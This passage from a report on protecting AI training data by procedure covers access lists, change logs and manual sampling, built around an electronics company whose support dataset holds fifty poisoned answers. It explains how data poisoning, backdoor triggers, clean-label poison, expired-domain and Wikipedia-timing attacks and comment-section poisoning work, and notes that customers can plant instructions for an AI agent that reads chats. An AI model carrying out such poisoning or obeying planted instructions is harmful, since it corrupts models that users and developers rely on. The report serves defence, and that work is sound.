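# Protecting training data by procedure: access lists, modification logs and manual sampling

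## Training data, its integrity and the ways it is attacked

Training data is the set of examples an AI model learns from. During training, software shows the model these examples and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the output comes closer to the examples. The model's behaviour comes from the data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a person who can change the data can change what the model does.

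Many organisations protect their training data through procedures carried out by people, without relying on software that detects tampering. They list who may change the data, log every change, review the log before a training run, and have somebody read a sample of the data. How much protection this gives depends on the dataset's size, its source and who is trying to corrupt it.

### Records, pre-training and fine-tuning

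A record is one unit of training data that a reviewer can read and judge, such as a document, a question with its answer, or an image with its label.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn in stages that use very different records. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers collect most of that data from the public web and count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. At three words to every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about sixty thousand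 years to read that much.

Fine-tuning follows pre-training and adapts the model to a task or a style of answering. The datasets are far smaller, and people usually write or select the records with some care. Vassilev and colleagues, in their diagram of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, label the raw internet text as large in quantity and low in quality, and the example answers for fine-tuning as small in quantity and high in quality. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that such answers often come from outside contractors.

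Procedural protection is much more practical for a fine-tuning set than for a copy of the web, because a team can track everyone who edits a fine-tuning set and read a noticeable part of it, and nobody can do either for web data.

### What integrity means

In everyday security, data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. Official definitions add to this to varying degrees. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance issued in May by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, takes its wording from a US intelligence lexicon. Under that definition, data has integrity to the extent that its origin and history justify trusting it and that it follows the organisation's rules about how pieces of data relate to one another. For data that moves between systems, the definition adds the degree to which it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE".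 An NPE is a non-person entity, such as a script that runs overnight.

NIST's *data integrity* entry defines the term more narrowly, as the property that data "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner". *Data Integrity*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, reproduces a similarly narrow note from an industrial-automation standard. On that reading, integrity concerns whether the values have stayed constant, not what they mean or whether their source deserves trust.

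The two readings lead to different conclusions when a contractor delivers a poisoned batch and the customer accepts it without noticing. If nobody alters the batch afterwards, it has integrity in NIST's sense, but its integrity is doubtful under the joint guidance, where trust depends partly on origin.

A workable definition of training-data integrity is that the data used in training is what the organisation approved, and that only people allowed to change it have done so, in ways the organisation accepted. Approval is a human judgement and can be wrong, so a dataset can meet this definition and still contain poisoned data that the approver overlooked.

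Integrity is easy to confuse with three neighbouring properties.

**Quality** means how accurate and useful the data is. An accurate dataset may still have been tampered with. For example, someone could replace two hundred correct answers with others that are also correct but all mention the same brand. Conversely, a dataset full of spelling mistakes may be exactly what the organisation approved.

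**Provenance** is the history of data, which NIST's *provenance* entry defines as the chronology of its origin, development, ownership, location and changes. A good history helps an investigator find where a bad record entered the dataset, but a supplier with flawless documentation can still deliver poisoned data.

**Confidentiality** is protection against people reading data they have no right to read. It is separate from integrity, because a dataset can leak without being altered, and an employee authorized to open a secret dataset may still poison it. Permission to read and permission to write therefore need to be managed separately.

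### Data poisoning and its varieties

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves. It differs from ordinary error in intent, though a poisoned record and a careless one can look alike. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a compromised model. Controls on a dataset don't protect against model poisoning. The review also notes that almost all published attacks insert or replace text, and that hardly anyone has studied what an attacker could do by deleting records.

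Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. *For example, if someone swaps the labels on thousands of pet photos, a model trained on them confuses cats with dogs in all kinds of photos.* Vassilev and colleagues note that simple label-swapping may require changing a large percentage of the data, and that the damage usually shows up in standard performance figures. Even basic testing therefore has a fair chance of revealing it.

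Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour only on chosen inputs or topics. For example, a poisoned travel assistant might give the wrong closing time for one museum and the right one for all the others. Average scores barely move, so a routine test is unlikely to reveal the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommend ordinary access controls, among other measures. In the research literature, "targeted" can also describe an attack that forces one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

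A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is in the input. For example, a model might answer in English until a certain phrase appears in the question, and then continue in German. Souly and colleagues built this backdoor and another that made a model produce gibberish. Early attacks on language models used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists whole sentences, writing styles and faint patterns in images. A tester who does not know the trigger will almost never type it by chance, so the model can pass its usual evaluation with the backdoor in place.

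To use a backdoor, an attacker has to get poisoned data into the training set and later get the trigger into the model's input. Targeted poisoning on a topic requires only the first step, because ordinary users activate it whenever they ask about the topic.

Clean-label poison is a poisoned record whose label or answer looks correct to a human reader. For example, an attacker might take a photo of a cat, correctly labelled "cat", and shift some pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The term describes how the record looks, whereas "targeted" and "backdoor" describe what the poison does to the model, so a single attack can be both a backdoor and clean-label. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters only the label, only the content, or both. Clean-label poison alters only the content.

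Fendley and colleagues define a clean label as one that is correct "as judged by a human labeler", so a reviewer who checks only whether each label is correct will pass clean-label poison every time. Some attackers use clean labels because they have no control over labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a public analysis service but antivirus software assigns the label. An outsider therefore controls only the file's content. An employee who could also change the labels might still leave them correct to avoid attention.

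### Who can introduce poison

Four kinds of people are in a position to put poison into a training set, and they enter at different points.

An **insider with write access** is someone whose job includes editing the data, such as a data engineer or a support manager who corrects old answers. They don't need to break in, they know what a normal record looks like, and they may know which records colleagues tend to check.

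An intruder can use an insider's account by stealing a password or taking over a logged-in computer. The modification log then records every change the intruder makes under the name of an employee who knows nothing about it. The NSA advises whoever acquires data to secure it against "insider threats and malicious network activity" from the moment it arrives.

A **supplier or labelling contractor** sells a dataset, writes the answers or assigns the labels. Any poison is added before delivery, so the organisation's own records show a single authorised import. Souly and colleagues consider it possible for an attacker to infiltrate such contractors, but they say the feasibility of this route is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web.

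An **outsider whose content is collected** can attack without touching the organisation's systems, by publishing something and waiting for a data collector to pick it up. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. NSA estimates that enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and expect volunteers to correct it too late. A company that reuses its customer chats for training is similarly exposed to its own customers.

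The public record of real attacks is short. Vassilev and colleagues describe three:

- In 2016 users of Twitter poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within a day.
- At about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter.
- Somebody submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the VirusTotal scanning service so that it would misclassify the whole family.

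All three attacks came from outside, against systems that kept learning from public input. They are little evidence of how often insiders or contractors do the same thing, because an employee who quietly edits a few dozen records may never be noticed, while a crowd corrupting a chatbot in public is hard to miss.

### A running example

Suppose a company sells household electronics and fine-tunes a customer-support model on 50,000 records, each containing a customer's question and the answer the model should give. The company reviewed an earlier version of this dataset and approved it for training (the "approved version"). Since then, 2,000 records have changed because staff corrected answers after a change in the returns policy, a contractor delivered a batch of new records, and a script imported some recent chats.

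Fifty of the 2,000 training records are poisoned. In each, a customer asks about a cracked screen, and the answer is polite and otherwise sound but recommends one particular repair shop that has no connection with the company. This is targeted poisoning without a trigger. A reviewer reads 200 records before the training run.

| Quantity | Records | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fine-tuning set | 50,000 | 100% |
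| Changed since the approved version | 2,000 | 4% |
| Poisoned, all among the changed records | 50 | 0.1% |
| Read by the reviewer | 200 | 0.4% |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Fifty is deliberately small because attacks can succeed with few records. In pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough, but nobody has shown that fifty would be enough for this model.

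One record in a thousand is poisoned across the whole dataset, but one in forty is poisoned among the changed records, so a reviewer who samples 200 records is much more likely to find a poisoned one by drawing them from the changed records. This works because the contractor added the poison after the last approval. If it had been in an earlier delivery, the fifty poisoned records would be among the 48,000 that nobody has touched since, and a list of recent changes would not include them. The company knows the other three numbers in the table, but it doesn't know that the fifty poisoned records exist.

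## What counts as a procedural control, and what official guidance asks for

The electronics company's access list, change log and manual review of 200 records are all procedural controls. A procedural control is a safeguard that relies on people following a rule and leaving evidence that they did, rather than on software detecting the problem.

A procedural control needs both the rule and the evidence that someone followed it. If a company expects someone to look over the data before training but that person keeps no record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the check took place or whether it covered a contractor's batch. If the reviewer instead lists the numbers of the 200 records they checked, with a verdict and a date beside each, a colleague can reread ten of them and see whether they agree. Evidence without a rule is no better, because a company can log changes for years without anyone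 reading the log.

### Prevention and detection

A preventive control stops a bad change from happening, and a detective control finds it afterwards. Access lists are preventive, because somebody who can't edit the dataset can't poison it directly. Logs and manual sampling are detective, because they can only reveal changes that have already been made. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, uses the same distinction. It classes its rule on who may access training data as preventative, and its rule on checking the data before use as detective and corrective, since the rule also requires removing any suspicious entries found.

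The company needs both kinds of control. An access list would have let the poisoned batch through because the company had agreed to take data from the contractor, so only the log and the reviewer could reveal it. But the reviewer will never see most of the 48,000 older records, and the access list keeps strangers from editing those.

Detection also has to happen before training, because deleting a poisoned record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a regularly updated guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, warns that nobody can apply data quality checks retroactively to a trained model. Monitoring the finished model is a poor substitute for checking the data. The NSA suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance more likely points to an attack, and a gradual one to drift, in which real-world inputs slowly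 move away from the training data. The fifty targeted repair-shop records would probably cause neither kind of change.

### Where procedure ends and automation starts

A control is procedural if a person decides whether a particular change looks wrong and the software only stores, blocks or calculates. If the software picks out the suspicious records, the control is automated detection. Almost every team uses software for something, so its presence alone doesn't settle which kind a control is.

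A change log in a spreadsheet is clearly a procedural control. Staff type in what they changed and why, and somebody reads it later. The spreadsheet doesn't record or check changes automatically, so the log is complete only if staff remember to enter every change and do so honestly.

Version history is partly automatic and partly procedural. Many document and code-storage systems automatically save each edit with the account name and time, which gives a more complete record than a spreadsheet. But the history only shows which account changed which answer, and when. A person still has to read the new answer and judge whether it is right.

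File permissions are the hardest control to classify. If the shared drive blocks edits from anyone outside the support team, it does so even when nobody is paying attention, which makes the block a technical control. But the software does not detect poisoned data; it only enforces a person's decision about who belongs on the list. A company can easily have the list without the permissions, and then it relies on everyone to respect the list.

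A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Any edit, even an extra comma, will in practice change the code, but the new code doesn't show whether the edit corrected a typo or inserted fifty poisoned answers. If a manager computes the hash of the approved dataset, writes it on paper, and computes it again on the morning of the training run, this is a procedural control, because the manager has to remember the check, compare the codes and decide what to do if they differ. If the training program compared the codes itself and refused to start after a mismatch, the check would be an automated control.

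An anomaly detector is an automated control that compares records with one another and flags those that look statistically unusual. OWASP suggests setting more than one threshold, so that the software filters out the most unusual records and raises an alert about moderately unusual ones. A person may then investigate the alerts, but this differs from manual sampling because a poisoned record that isn't statistically unusual never reaches that person.

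### Why small teams rely on procedure

A small team usually already has what it needs for procedural controls: a shared drive, a spreadsheet and staff who can recognize a correct answer. At one minute per record, the company's reviewer needs three hours and twenty minutes to read 200 records. Reading all 2,000 changed records would take about 33 hours, less than a working week. Reading all 50,000 would take nearly five months of full-time work, and few companies would pay for that before each training run.

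Automated detection requires different skills. OWASP notes that teams typically find the right thresholds by experiment, and that false alarms can lead them to remove rare but valid records. Some methods also require access to a model's internals. Activation clustering, for example, looks for poisoned records by the distinctive pattern of activity they produce in the model's artificial neurons. A company that fine-tunes through a supplier's online service often can't see that activity.

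Staff also know things that aren't in the dataset. A support manager knows that the company has no connection with the repair shop. A program that looks for unusual text doesn't have that information unless somebody supplies it.

Official advice nevertheless leans towards automation. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) supplements NIST's general advice on writing secure software. It recommends that organisations build automated toolchains, or sets of connected programs, which should ideally do "the vast majority of the work" of securing AI development. The aim is to reduce human effort, particularly at the scale at which AI developers often work. This is a strong reason to automate checks on a copy of the web, but a much weaker one when the dataset is 2,000 edited support answers.

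### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA and its partner agencies wrote *AI Data Security* mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They present their advice as best practice, so an electronics retailer doesn't have to follow it. Five of their recommendations concern who changes a dataset and what happens before a training run.

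The agencies recommend an **append-only ledger**, a database in which people can add entries but can't alter old ones. If somebody permanently crops an image, the cropped version goes in as a new entry with a note of the change. The agencies accept that an organisation may sometimes need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

**Signed revisions.** The original data should carry a digital signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file hasn't changed since.

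**Access controls.** Organisations should sort their data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.

**Sanitisation.** The agencies say organisations should clean the data regularly, especially before "each and every" training or fine-tuning run. They name filtering, sampling and normalisation (putting values into a common form) as methods.

Whoever opens the database for a training run should verify its certificate, an electronic document that ties a key to its owner. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database for modifications.

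People can do part of each of these without special tools, but none of them entirely:

| Recommendation | What people can do by hand | What needs software |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only ledger | Write down every change and the reason for it | Make later alterations to an entry detectable |
| Signed revisions | Put a name or initials beside each change | Tie a signature to the exact content |
| Access controls | Decide who may edit the data | Block everyone else |
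| Sanitisation | Read records and remove bad ones | Screen all 50,000 records |
| Certificate check | Cancel the run and investigate | Verify the certificate |

The manual versions vary a lot in quality. A bound notebook with numbered pages works reasonably well as an append-only ledger, because a missing page is obvious. A spreadsheet is worse, because anyone with edit permission can usually rewrite old entries, and the change won't show on the sheet. Typed initials prove almost nothing, because anyone can type them. The decision to abort depends most on people, and a failed check gives no protection if the manager starts the run anyway to meet a launch date.

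A company that followed all five recommendations could still train on the poisoned batch. The contractor's signature would be valid and the certificate would pass. Sanitisation is the only one of the five that examines what the records contain.

Once somebody found a poisoned answer, the other four would help the company find everything else the same contractor had delivered and check it first.

The NSA also advises customers who use outside data to consider asking the supplier for a formal certification that it knows of no compromised data in its systems. This control is purely procedural and covers only what the supplier knows. If one of the contractor's employees had secretly planted the fifty records, the contractor's director could still sign the certification in good faith.

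### Whether reading the data is enough

HITRUST offers the clearest support for manual review. It requires organisations to check data for suspicious values or patterns that could be malicious before using it for training or fine-tuning. They may do so "using statistical methods, through manual inspection, or through automated means", so a company can meet this requirement by manual inspection alone.

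Booth and colleagues give manual reading a lower status. Their practice PW.3, "Confirm the Integrity of Training, Testing, Fine-Tuning, and Aligning Data Before Use", includes the high-priority task of analysing data for signs of "data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" before using it. They say an organisation should verify the data's integrity and, where known, its provenance, and should choose suitable methods of analysis, such as anomaly detection, filtering or fact-checking, but they list human examination of the data only as something to consider.

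That doesn't rule out a manual check. Booth and colleagues describe their document as a starting point rather than a checklist, and they expect organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility. A small team could argue that reading the data suits a small dataset of plain questions and answers. It would have to make that argument itself, whereas a company seeking HITRUST's certificate can cite the words "manual inspection".

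OWASP recommends automated methods for most of the work and human oversight for critical data. It also warns that ordinary quality checks aren't sufficient, because they are designed to catch accidental errors and an attacker's errors are deliberate. At the electronics company, a reviewer who checks only spelling, tone and the returns policy is doing an ordinary quality check. To look for poison, the reviewer also has to ask who would benefit from an answer.

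In discussing websites that anyone can edit, the NSA says that review by trusted curators has limits because some edits, such as clean-label poison, look valid to human readers. The agency does not reject manual review or endorse it as sufficient.

### What software has to enforce

Guidance leaves less room for manual methods of controlling access. HITRUST requires organisations to restrict training data under the principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their work requires. It also requires approvals, revocations and periodic access reviews, all of which people can carry out with a list and a calendar. But users must log in with multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code from a phone) or something similarly strong, which a written rule cannot provide.

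OWASP likewise asks for technical access control and monitoring for suspicious edits, such as those made outside office hours. Booth and colleagues give high priority to protecting training data from unauthorised modification and recommend monitoring its integrity continuously. They don't specify how, but continuous monitoring is hard to imagine without software.

This difference makes sense because a person reading an answer brings knowledge and judgement that a program may lack, while guarding a file requires very little of either. The task is to refuse the same people every time, at any hour. Software does that better, and it is cheap. Ordinary cloud storage with individual accounts, permissions and a second login step covers much of what HITRUST asks for on access.

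OWASP also publishes a more demanding document for people who test systems, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. It lists 191 requirements, and its opening chapter covers the integrity and traceability of training data. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 to cases such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends aiming for at least Level 2 for most systems in live use. It says the standard is not a governance framework and is meant to supply technical controls that a tester can verify, so a written policy alone would give a tester little to verify.

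### Having a rule and following it

Procedural controls depend on people following the rule, so an outsider can't assess them just by reading it. HITRUST therefore has assessors look separately at policy, procedure and implementation. For the electronics company, the policy might be one sentence stating that nobody trains a model on unchecked data. The procedure would specify who reads the records, how that person picks them and what happens to a suspicious one. Implementation would be the reviewer's list of 200 records with verdicts and dates.

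A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. A careful employee may read every new record without a written procedure, but the reading may stop when that employee is away. Another company may have an excellent written procedure that nobody has opened since the last audit. HITRUST's assessors also examine whether the organisation measures how well the control works and has a process for dealing with the problems it finds.

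The certificate as a whole has up to 44 AI-specific requirements, and HITRUST offers it to organisations that provide AI systems, not to those that only use them. An applicant can sometimes rely on its supplier's controls. HITRUST gives the example of a software vendor that uses an OpenAI model without fine-tuning it and would probably want to rely on OpenAI's protection of the original training data. The electronics company could do the same for the model it started from, but a supplier can hardly vouch for the 50,000 support answers that the company collected itself.

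HITRUST also expects organisations that produce machine-learning models to evaluate at least twice a year whether their training data needs extra measures against poisoning, and to document the evaluation. They must repeat it after a security incident involving the AI system. This is a procedural control over the choice of technical ones. An organisation may decide that no extra measures are needed, but it must document that decision.

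A bill of materials lists the data, models and other components that go into an AI system. OWASP notes that such a list "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate, a review, or a query" that uses it. The same is true of a modification log. If a company can start a training run without anyone having read the log, the log can only help explain a poisoning attack after it happens.

### The missing number

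Neither the NSA nor Booth and colleagues say how many records a person should read. OWASP gives no figure in its advice on data quality, and HITRUST gives none in its requirement to check data before use.

The NSA and HITRUST both mention sampling, but neither reference specifies how many records a company's reviewer should read in each training run. The NSA lists "sampling" alongside filtering and normalisation as a way to sanitise data by reducing the influence of outliers. It probably means selecting which data to train on, with no mention of a person reading the selection. HITRUST tells its assessors to use a "sample based test" where possible, meaning that they check the control is working by, for instance, picking a few past training runs and asking for evidence of the review.

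A universal figure would be hard to justify, because the right number depends on how many poisoned records there are, how well a reader recognises them and whether the reader draws from the whole dataset or only from recent changes. But because the guidance gives no figure, a company that reads 20 records and one that reads 2,000 can both report that they inspected their data manually, and a customer who sees only that statement can't tell them apart. The electronics company chose to read 200 and has to work out for itself its chance of finding one of the fifty.

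## Access lists: who is able to change the data

An access list is the written record of who may read, change or approve changes to a dataset. A company uses it to limit how many people can add poisoned data, so that reviewers have less of it to look for. The list takes an afternoon to write, but people who can change the data are often missing from it.

### Read, write and approve

Read rights let a person open and copy the data. Write rights let them add, edit or delete records. Deletion matters because a support model trained without the records about a faulty battery won't learn about the fault. Approval rights let a person accept changes into the version the company will train on.

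Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their work requires, applies separately to each right, such as reading or changing data. For example, OWASP notes that application engineers may have to work with the real training data but don't need to change it. It suggests storing the data in separate areas and giving people access only to the areas they work in. Engineers who collect and process the data could have one area, and those who train the model another. Access should also be limited in time. A temporary employee who updates answers after a change in the returns policy needs write access only to those answers and only for two weeks.

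Separation of duties is the rule that the person who makes a change cannot also approve it. An editor who wants to plant fifty answers then has to deceive or recruit a second person. How much this helps depends on how carefully the second person checks the changes. An approver who accepts 2,000 changes with one click adds very little, and two colleagues who approve each other's work every week may well stop reading it. The rule fails completely if the approver can also edit, because they could alter the dataset after approving it.

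OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, such as its standing instructions. A third role makes sense for training data too, because whoever starts the training run may be able to replace the approved file.

### Drawing up the list

The procedure has five steps:

1. **List every place that holds the data.** The electronics company has a master file on the shared drive, a nightly backup, a folder for the contractor's deliveries, the chat database that the import script reads, and a copy on the training server. Locking the master file achieves little if the training run reads an unlocked copy.
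2. **For each place, list every person and program able to write to it.** The names should come from the permission settings of each system. A manager who writes them down from memory will produce a list of who ought to have access.
3. **Remove every right that nobody can justify.** If no one can name a task that requires the right, it goes. This occasionally breaks a job that everyone had forgotten about, so it helps to note what was removed.
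4. **Name an approver who cannot edit.** In a small team this often means taking write access away from the manager.
5. **Repeat the exercise at fixed intervals and whenever someone leaves.** HITRUST leaves the interval to each organisation's own policy. Job changes need the same treatment as departures. They are easier to miss, because the employee's account stays open and the old rights stay with it.

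### Listed access and effective access

Effective access is what a person or program can actually do to the data, which can differ greatly from what the access list permits. A recent criminal case in Beijing seems to be an example. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. According to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, he logged in without permission to a server cluster that was no longer in use and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of training data belonging to the company's AI games department. DoNews labels its summary as machine-generated, so the details may be unreliable. If they are right, the retired cluster still held important data and he could still log in to it. He deleted the data rather than poisoning it, but someone who can delete files can usually alter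 them too.

The electronics company's list has eight names: five support agents who correct answers, the support manager and two data engineers. When the company reviews its permission settings, it finds fourteen more people who can change what ends up in the dataset.

| Route to the data | People not on the list | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the shared drive | 2 | Keeps the rights, but only on separate maintenance accounts |
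| Restoring backups | 1 | Requires the approver's consent for each restoration |
| A shared "support" login | 3 | Closes the login |
| A former employee's account | 1 | Closes the account |
| The script that imports chats | 2 | Treats a change to the script as a change to the dataset |
| The contractor's delivery folder | 5 | Holds each delivery there until the approver accepts it |

Administrators are a permanent exception to least privilege, because somebody has to be able to repair the system and administrators can usually give themselves any right they lack. A separate maintenance account at least shows when an administrator used those powers.

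The shared login gives three extra people access to the data, and the account name doesn't show which of its users made a change. Backups are also a risk. Restoring one can bring back records that a reviewer has removed, and anyone who can edit a backup can get their changes into the data the next time it is restored.

The two developers can't open the master file, but they can edit the script that writes to it. One added line could make the script replace a phrase in every chat it imports. OWASP extends this concern to outside software, warning that malicious data-processing libraries, or even the training framework, could gain access to training data. The company can list its own developers, but it probably can't list everyone who contributed to the libraries they use.

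The contractor's five writers have no account at the company at all, because a data engineer on the list imports their answers.

The inventory also shows that two programs, the import script and an AI agent, write to the dataset. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. The company uses this one to tidy the wording of answers, and it logs in with a data engineer's credentials. Both programs count as non-person entities in NSA's definition of integrity.

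An agent is harder to place on a list than a script because its actions depend on the text it reads. If it reads customer chats, a customer can try to plant an instruction in one, so people who have never had an account may partly control what the agent writes. A sensible arrangement is to give the agent its own account and let it write only to a draft file, which a person then approves. OWASP also advises keeping credentials out of any configuration an agent can read.

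The company also reviews the original eight people's access. The manager gives up write access and becomes the approver. Two support agents haven't corrected an answer for a year, and one engineer only trains models, so all three keep only read access. This leaves 14 people who can change the data, down from 22, and the company now knows about all of them instead of only eight.

### Insiders who are on the list

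Even if an access list is accurate, someone on it may abuse their permission to change the data. Two well-documented incidents at AI companies resemble this, although neither is known to have involved poisoned training records.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or large models, and called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources.

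The extent of the tampering is still disputed. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, reports that a court of first instance ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. He admits stopping a colleague's programs, by his count about five times in ten days, but denies poisoning anything. Former colleagues responded with a technical report in which they allege nearly five months of sabotage, including scripts designed to look like hardware faults. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which summarises their report, cautions that it is one side's account and that he has not publicly answered it. ByteDance has appealed and the case is pending, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

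In every version of the story, the intern was on the team and had a working account, so a list of authorised people would have included him. The list became useful after he was discovered. He says the company quickly revoked his access to all its systems, including the office chat.

Narrower access rights might have helped earlier, since an intern needs to be able to stop his own experiments but seldom anyone else's. Huxiu also mentions that one affected project kept its text features, which are captions converted into numbers for training, on a server shared by the whole group. No one is known to have altered them, but if every member could write to the folder that held them, any member could have changed the training data without opening the original captions.

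The case also suggests that the inventory should include training code, because a program that loads records can skip or rewrite some of them before they reach the model without changing the approved dataset in storage.

The second incident took place at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to the company's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each user's question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI did not name the person or explain in detail how the change got through. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

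xAI already had separation of duties. Its statement says that the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", and it promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". The promise implies that at least one employee previously could. So a reviewer had to approve changes on paper, but the system accepted them without approval. A company with the same arrangement for its training data would have the same weakness.

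### Authors who are on no list

Unlike insiders, the people who write web data are almost all unknown to the company. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of what this allows, and the dollar figures in the NSA's guidance match those in the paper.

Researchers examined ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses. An attacker can poison such a dataset by buying expired domains that appear in its list. They looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, checked which of the expired ones were for sale, and ranked these by the number of images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. $1,000 would have bought control of roughly 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset, depending on which one, and older datasets were generally more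 exposed.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such a small share could matter. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

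Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month in order of article number, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given page, usually to within about half an hour. About 32% of volunteers' corrections took more than an hour. Using this timing and data on past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the copied articles. They did not change any pages themselves.

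Carlini and colleagues wrote that the 6.5% figure holds "absent any other defensive measures." They expected limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts to keep a real attacker well below it. The NSA repeats the figure without this caveat.

These numbers describe the web of 2022 and 2023, and several things have changed:

- **Hashes.** After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a hash of each image, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such hashes. The check is also expensive in lost data. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.
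- **Wikipedia's share.** Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent collection of pre-training text. Even if an attacker reached the full 6.5%, that would be about one document in 23,000.
- **Comment sections.** Graf and colleagues studied a route that requires no expired domains and no timing. An attacker posts automated comments on many websites and waits for a crawler to collect them.

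The smaller share of Wikipedia is still a concern, because 6.5% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles would be several hundred thousand, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in their experiments.

Graf and colleagues estimated in stages how often a poisoned web comment would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and about 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. The researchers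 simulated the attack and posted nothing on live websites. Poisoned advertisements failed because their text never reached the plain-text version.

Some people whose writing ends up in training data influence models without breaking any rules. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers who work on Wikipedia's coverage of animal welfare, influence language models. The edits are factual, comply with Wikipedia's policies and have survived its normal editorial review. Whether or not this counts as poisoning, the group influenced models without access to any developer's systems.

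Developers cannot use an access list to control who publishes the web content they crawl, so their available defences are ways of choosing which data to accept. The NSA suggests trusting a web-crawled image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. If an organisation lacks the resources to check web-crawled data, the NSA advises it not to use the data until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

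The electronics company has the same problem on a small scale. Its script imports chats, and customers write half of each one. A repair shop's owner could pose as a customer and praise the shop in dozens of conversations. He couldn't write the company's answers, but a support agent might politely agree with him, and the script might save the exchange as an example.

### What the list does for the fifty records

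An access list keeps unauthorized people out of the master file if software enforces it. Here, the file permissions block the repair shop's owner, and they now also block the former employee and the three people who used the shared login.

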